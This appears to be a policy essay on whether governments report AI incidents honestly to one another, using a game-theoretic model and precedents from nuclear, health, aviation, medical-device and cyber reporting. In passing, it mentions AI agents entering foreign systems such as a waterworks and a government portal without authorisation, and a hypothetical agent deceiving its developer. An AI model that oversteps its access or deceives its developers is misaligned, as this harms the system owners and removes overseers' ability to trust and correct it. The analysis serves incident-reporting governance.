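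The Chinese version is enough to keep spoiled vaccines from reaching patients in Qingdao, but it does not help Chinese warehouses that use ColdGate without Corran's agent. The Qingdao engineers will also learn from it that there is a way into their system, and they may find the flaw in their own server records. If they find it on 14 April, their company has to report it to the ministry by 16 April, six days before the repair. The United States should send the alert anyway, because a delay could let spoiled vaccines reach patients, and ask ColdGate's maker to suggest a temporary protection to its customers at once.

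Warehouse operators learn from the public version that they should install the repair, and other developers learn to test whether their agents treat alarms as a nuisance. But attackers may be able to locate the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version, and then use it against warehouses that have not installed the repair. Recorded Future notes that known flaws remain highly effective for attackers because organisations install repairs so unevenly.

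## Whether governments report honestly to each other

Even where the law allows a warning, a government may prefer to keep quiet. Admitting a failure can embarrass ministers, drive customers away from a national company and give a rival information to exploit. No higher authority can force a state to make such an admission, so an exchange of warnings lasts only if its members think they gain from it. Governments have a mixed record of reporting honestly to each other in older fields, from nuclear power to cybersecurity.

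### Two kinds of return

Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) is about how states can cooperate without anyone to enforce the rules. Keohane distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which states trade things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which they follow a shared practice without keeping strict accounts. This distinction drew on the sociologist Peter Blau, who observed that people need to trust each other when they leave the return unspecified, but not when they fix the terms of a trade precisely.

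When two governments exchange incident warnings, one has to report first, without knowing whether the other ever will. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that whoever moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other side. Under diffuse reciprocity, states don't have to match each warning with another, but a state can then receive warnings for years and send none.

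### When honesty pays

A simple repeated game illustrates what honesty depends on. Its numbers are not estimates. Suppose two states each have one AI incident a year, and each decides whether to report it to the other. A state loses c by sending a report and gains b, which is larger than c, by receiving one. Each state values next year's payoffs at a fraction d of this year's. If a state conceals an incident, the other finds out with probability p, and if it does, it ends the exchange for good.

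1. While both states are honest, each gains b − c a year.
2. All the future years of exchange together are worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) today.
3. A state that conceals an incident saves c now, but has a probability p of losing that whole future.
4. Honesty therefore pays when c ≤ p·d(b − c)/(1 − d).

With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the future of the exchange is worth nine times one year's gain. If a report is worth 3 to the receiver, the yearly gain is 2 and the future is worth 18, so a government does better by reporting honestly as long as the chance of discovery is at least 1 in 18, or about 6 percent. If a report is worth only 1.2, the future is worth 1.8 and the chance of discovery has to be at least about 56 percent.

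| Value of a report to the receiver | Chance of discovery needed if d = 0.9 | Chance needed if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 56% | Honesty never pays |

The right-hand column could describe a government that expects to lose an election next year, or one that thinks the other side will soon abandon the exchange anyway. Keohane cites the result that if both players in a game of this type know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Some uncertainty about when the game will end can restore cooperation. A channel with a fixed expiry date and no provision for renewal would therefore be a poor design.

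The game also assumes that the injured state punishes the other by ending the exchange permanently. Real governments rarely do this, partly because they would lose the warnings too. If the injured state suspends the exchange for only three years, the chance of discovery needed in the favourable case rises from about 6 percent to about 20 percent.

### When one state has more to report

Suppose one state has nine incidents a year and the other has two, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. The first state loses 9 by sending its reports and gains 6 from those it receives, a net loss of 3 a year. The second loses 2 and gains 27, a net gain of 25. Together they gain 22, but the first state will leave the exchange if it considers only its own balance.

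This resembles the position of the United States, which is home to many of the developers whose models fail abroad. The second state could make up the difference with something else worth at least 3, such as test results in its own languages or samples of new deepfakes. Its two reports might also be worth more than 3 each if they describe failures that the developer has never seen. Otherwise the first state has to value the practice as a whole enough to accept an uneven balance, which is called diffuse reciprocity.

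### What the game leaves out

The most important omission is the sender's own gain from a warning. When an American AI agent gets into a Chinese waterworks, the US government wants Chinese officials to know it was an accident. A warning may also protect the sender's own citizens abroad and save it from a worse scandal later. If this gain is worth 0.5, the sender's net loss from a report falls from 1 to 0.5. In the unfavourable case, where a report is worth only 1.2 to the receiver, the required chance of discovery drops from about 56 percent to about 8 percent. If a state gains more than it loses by reporting, it should report even to a partner that never does.

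In the game, every incident is also equally damaging to admit. In practice the worst incidents tend to be the most damaging, so a government could report minor faults for years and still hide a disaster. A good record of reporting small incidents is therefore only weak evidence that a government will report a large one.

Governments may also fail to report incidents because they do not know about them. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* in *International Organization* (1986), argued that models of repeated games give too little weight to what happens inside states. A provincial official may hide an outbreak from the capital, and an AI developer may hide a break-in from its regulator. If partners have a one-in-ten chance each year of mistaking a government's ignorance for concealment and leaving, the exchange will last ten years on average, even between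 honest governments.

### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Salo's *Information exchange after Chernobyl* recounts that Sweden and Finland announced raised radiation levels on 28 April, and early rumours blamed a Swedish plant. The weather and the mix of radioactive substances then pointed to a Soviet reactor. The Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening.

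The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had no mandate to ask its members for measurements, but 23 of them sent some voluntarily. The Soviet authorities became much more open once their neighbours knew about the accident, and from 9 May they also supplied daily readings from seven stations, most of them along the country's western border.

Governments took four months to finish a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The state must first report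 the nature, time and place of the accident, then add further details, including the assumed cause, as they become available. Every member must keep a contact point available at all times.

The convention has no penalties. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The convention had 134 member states at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA.

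The treaty's hardest known test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that is not normally in the air. The IAEA's emergency centre formally asked European networks for their measurements and collected about 400 results, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. According to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French regulator ASN, no country told the agency that it was the source, although this was "required by the 1986 convention".

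Russia's own weather service had measured ruthenium at 986 times the usual background near the Mayak nuclear plant in the Urals. Russia still denied any incident at its nuclear facilities, as AFP reported in *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, by the European regulators' group ENSREG, places the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. A Russian-led international commission met twice without agreeing on the source, and the Europeans asked to take measurements on site, without success.

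*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that ruthenium caught in air filters was consistent with civilian nuclear work. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reported that another study pointed to Mayak, though the plant and Russian officials still denied responsibility. Detection from outside Russia could identify a likely source but could not make Russia admit to the release.

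It is less certain that Russia broke the treaty. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger the public, so a lawyer could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. The government with the most to hide is the first to make that judgement. AI rules that depend on whether harm is "serious" give governments the same discretion.

Honest reporting is even harder to secure for military accidents. The convention does not cover nuclear weapons, although in 1986 the five nuclear-weapon states pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that Russia told the IAEA that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use.

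Two days after the explosion, some of Russia's seven stations in an international monitoring network stopped sending data. By 13 August, five had stopped. Russia blamed communication problems and pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. Whatever the cause, a state can lower the chance of discovery if it controls the sensors and they are on its own soil.

A government may be silent for reasons other than concealment. In March 2026, during military operations in Iran, the IAEA's emergency centre tried to reach the Iranian nuclear regulator and got no response (IAEA, 2026). The regulator's staff may have had no working line, or may have had more urgent things to do.

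Nuclear states share information about smaller events much more steadily. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) run a system through which governments report safety-related events at power plants to each other. Members sent 258 reports in 2012–2014, according to the NEA, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience* lists 246 for the next three years. That is about 84 a year, or roughly one for every five reactors worldwide. Each country names the people who may submit reports and pass them on, and these people meet regularly. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting in autumn 2025 with 35 participants from 23 countries and more than 20 presentations on recent events.

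Foreign sensors could not detect most of these events, since a faulty valve does not release a cloud that drifts across Europe. The governments report them anyway, probably because telling a closed circle of engineers about a valve does a government little harm, and because each country operates similar plants. In the game, a low c and a high b make honesty worthwhile even when p is close to zero. The counts do not show how many events the members left out.

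### Disease outbreaks

China's first cases of the respiratory disease SARS appeared in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 states adopted new International Health Regulations, which now bind 196 parties. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify the WHO.

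The regulations also make the WHO less dependent on governments to report openly. The WHO may act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states.

Reporting of disease outbreaks has become faster. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Emily Chan and colleagues examined 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified. Between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The revised International Health Regulations took effect only in 2007, so internet news and better laboratories probably explain much of the improvement.

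Reporting again worked less well in the hardest case, the outbreak of Covid-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allow. The more serious delays came before the notice and in the weeks after it, when officials were slow to release details such as the virus's genome. People still disagree about how much of this was due to concealment by local officials, concealment by the central government, or confusion.

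Governments that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, about two weeks after scientists had collected the first samples. Within days, Britain, the EU, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. During the West African Ebola epidemic, 58 countries disregarded or exceeded the WHO's advice on travel, according to Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare (2017).

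In the game, these bans raise c by an amount the reporting state cannot control. Each importing government acts sensibly from its own point of view, but together the bans give the next health minister a reason to delay reporting. The regulations require governments to justify measures that go beyond the WHO's advice, but set no penalty for those that cannot. South Africa reported anyway. Its laboratories publish openly, and other countries would soon have found the variant in arriving passengers.

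### Air accidents

International rules on air accidents, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), are older and more detailed. The state where an aircraft crashes must, with a minimum of delay, notify the airline's home state and the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. Those states may send representatives to join the investigation. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within 12 months. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

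The first notification has worked even between governments close to war. On 8 January 2020 Iranian missiles brought down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani five days earlier, and Iran had fired missiles at American bases that night. Because the aircraft was a Boeing, Iran still formally notified the American accident investigators, and they appointed a representative to the investigation.

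Iran reported the crash promptly but gave a false explanation. For three days it denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, and it admitted this only after Western governments had said they had evidence. French specialists read the flight recorders in July. Iran could report a crash to its enemy through a technical agency, but admitting that its armed forces were responsible was much more damaging.

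Final accident reports are often late or missing. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 214 accidents from 2018 to 2022 but only 96 reports that met the treaty's requirements. Investigators had published 31 of these within a year of the accident. Some states lack the money and expertise to investigate a crash, and others have political reasons for delay. After a China Eastern flight crashed in March 2022, American specialists helped read the recorders, but more than three years later China had not published a final report.

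Hiding a plane crash from other governments is nearly impossible, because relatives are waiting at the destination, the wreckage lies in a field, and the manufacturer needs to know whether the rest of its fleet is safe. The cause is much easier to hide, so in the game p is close to 1 for the crash and a good deal lower for its cause.

### Faulty medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators, runs a voluntary exchange for reports on serious problems with devices that other countries may also be using. Regulators keep confidential reports among themselves, so each participant can raise a suspicion before it has proof, without prompting a lawsuit or causing panic among patients.

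Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot compare what regulators reported with what they should have reported. The programme's survival suggests that its members find it useful, but it is weaker evidence that they report honestly.

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse shows the speed and the limits of this kind of cooperation. The company had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them in more than 60 countries. The French regulator took them off the market on 30 March 2010, and its British counterpart issued an alert the next day. The US Food and Drug Administration had inspected the factory in 2000, found serious faults and described them in a warning letter, but the letter concerned a different type of implant and did not lead anyone to uncover the fraud.

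The news spread quickly once the French regulator understood what it had found, but most of the damage happened in the years before. Regulators also find it easier than diplomats to report honestly, since a French official who reports a fraud by a French company is reporting someone else's misconduct. An AI regulator reporting on a developer would be in the same position, as long as its government did not treat the company as a national asset.

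### Cyberattacks

National cyber response teams share information every day, mostly without a treaty. Several of them formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990, after worms spread through early computer networks. FIRST now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. A team in Brazil that finds a hacked server in Poland can look up its Polish counterpart, send the server's address and ask for help. EU law requires national teams to inform other affected member states of a significant incident without undue delay.

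Technical teams from unfriendly countries can work together. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have held regular joint meetings since 2013, through several disputes over territory and trade. They share an interest in stopping criminals who attack all three countries, and a team reveals little about itself by sharing a server address.

Politics has broken some of these connections. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and suspended all Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. A bank in a third country that relied on a Russian team to take down a fraudulent server then had to find another way to do it.

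No state uses these channels to report attacks by its own intelligence services. Governments also hold back flaws they want to exploit, as the United States and China do with software vulnerabilities. Response teams are therefore most reliable when they report crime and accidents, which nobody in government planned.

### What went with honest reporting

Four features recur in the exchanges that worked: outsiders could discover the event, reporting brought little punishment, technical staff handled the messages, and they used the channel routinely. The table gives a rough judgement for each system.

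| System | Could outsiders discover the event? | Cost of reporting | Technical staff | Routine use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, if the release is large | High | Yes | Mostly exercises | Poor in the hardest cases |
| Smaller nuclear events | Seldom | Low | Yes | Yes | About 84 reports a year |
| Disease outbreaks | Increasingly | High, because of travel bans | Yes | Yes | Faster, but late in some major cases |
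| Air accidents | Almost always | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Good on notification, poor on final reports |
| Medical devices | Sometimes | Low | Yes | Yes | Active, but hard to measure |
| Cyber incidents | Often, by the victim | Low for crime, very high for espionage | Yes | Daily | Good on crime, absent on state attacks |

Six systems are too few to show which feature matters most. All six have technical staff, so having such staff cannot explain the differences between them. Honesty seems most closely related to how much a state stands to lose by reporting. States share minor nuclear events that nobody else could find, but the Soviet and Iranian governments both denied the truth or delayed admitting it, even though it was likely to come out within days.

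Discovery from outside still matters, because it shortens the time a government spends lying. The responsible governments admitted the main fact within three days of Chernobyl and of the missile strike near Tehran. Without foreign evidence they might have waited much longer, as the ruthenium case suggests.

Routine use of communication channels seems to help rivals in particular. The American and Soviet governments used their crisis hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the United States and China can keep up talks on shared risks when they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow, and both see some practical or strategic value. Their main example is a standing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Causation may also run the other way, since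 governments on better terms find it easier to meet.

### How AI compares

At least a few countries have the technical staff to check reports about AI. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can read a log and judge whether a developer's explanation is plausible. China has capable researchers too, but it sent political officials to the 2024 talks with the United States in Geneva, and neither government has published who will staff the new channel.

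Routine exchange between governments is just beginning. Joint tests in the network of AI safety institutes have given officials from ten members some practice in working together, though on test results rather than incidents. There is no public record of an incident message between the United States and China.

Reporting can also hurt a country's own developers. If a government admits a failure by one of them, other countries may ban the product, and competitors will quote the admission to customers. The nearest equivalent to a travel ban would be a rule that blocks every model from the reporting country, including those without the fault. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to limit any emergency restriction to the affected model and version, and to lift it once the developer has shown that the repair works. Judging by the health regulations, such a promise will be weak unless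 breaking it has some consequence.

Outside discovery is the least certain of the four. Victims, independent evaluators and journalists revealed incidents in 2026. But Services Australia did not notice an agent in its own portal for 12 weeks, until OpenAI wrote to it.

### Whether AI failures are too easy to hide

Sceptics can fairly object that these precedents make honest reporting on AI look more likely than it is. A crash leaves wreckage and an epidemic leaves patients, but an agent that deceives its developer inside a laboratory may leave no evidence outside the company's logs. Other governments may also not learn that a model has been stolen until somebody uses the copy. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, even on ordinary matters such as safety practices and testing.

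AI reports are also more sensitive. A report on a cracked wing may expose an aircraft maker's trade secrets, but it seldom helps a rival air force. An account of how a frontier model failed could reveal capabilities that matter for cyberattacks and intelligence work. A serious AI incident can therefore resemble the Russian missile accident more than a faulty valve, and states have been least willing to report accidents like the missile one.

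The two difficulties make each other worse. In the game with b = 3 and d = 0.9, doubling what a state loses by reporting, from 1 to 2, raises the chance of discovery needed for honest reporting from about 6 percent to about 22 percent. If AI incidents are also harder to discover, honesty can fail because the required chance is higher and the actual chance is lower.

The objection is strongest for events that stay inside a company. Once an agent accesses somebody else's system, the victim has server records that the developer's government cannot erase. A fault in a released model is also harder to hide than a single accident, because others can discover it for as long as the model stays in use. People in every country where the model runs may come across it, and anyone can test an open-weight model.

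A short warning seldom reveals trade secrets, so suppose the sender loses half as much by sending one as by sending a full report, and the receiver gains 2 instead of 3. The required chance of discovery then falls to about 4 percent, lower than for the full report. Aviation has ended up with a similar arrangement, in which countries promptly report nearly every crash but supply final reports much less consistently. Partners would learn that an AI system had failed and what to check, but they might wait years to learn the cause, or never learn it.

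Governments can also make concealment riskier. The nuclear convention does this in a small way. If a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined, the IAEA must, on request, look into setting up a radiation monitoring system there. The equivalent for AI would be to help countries without frontier developers search their own server records for traces of foreign agents. Australia could have used such help in June 2026, when the evidence was already on its own server.
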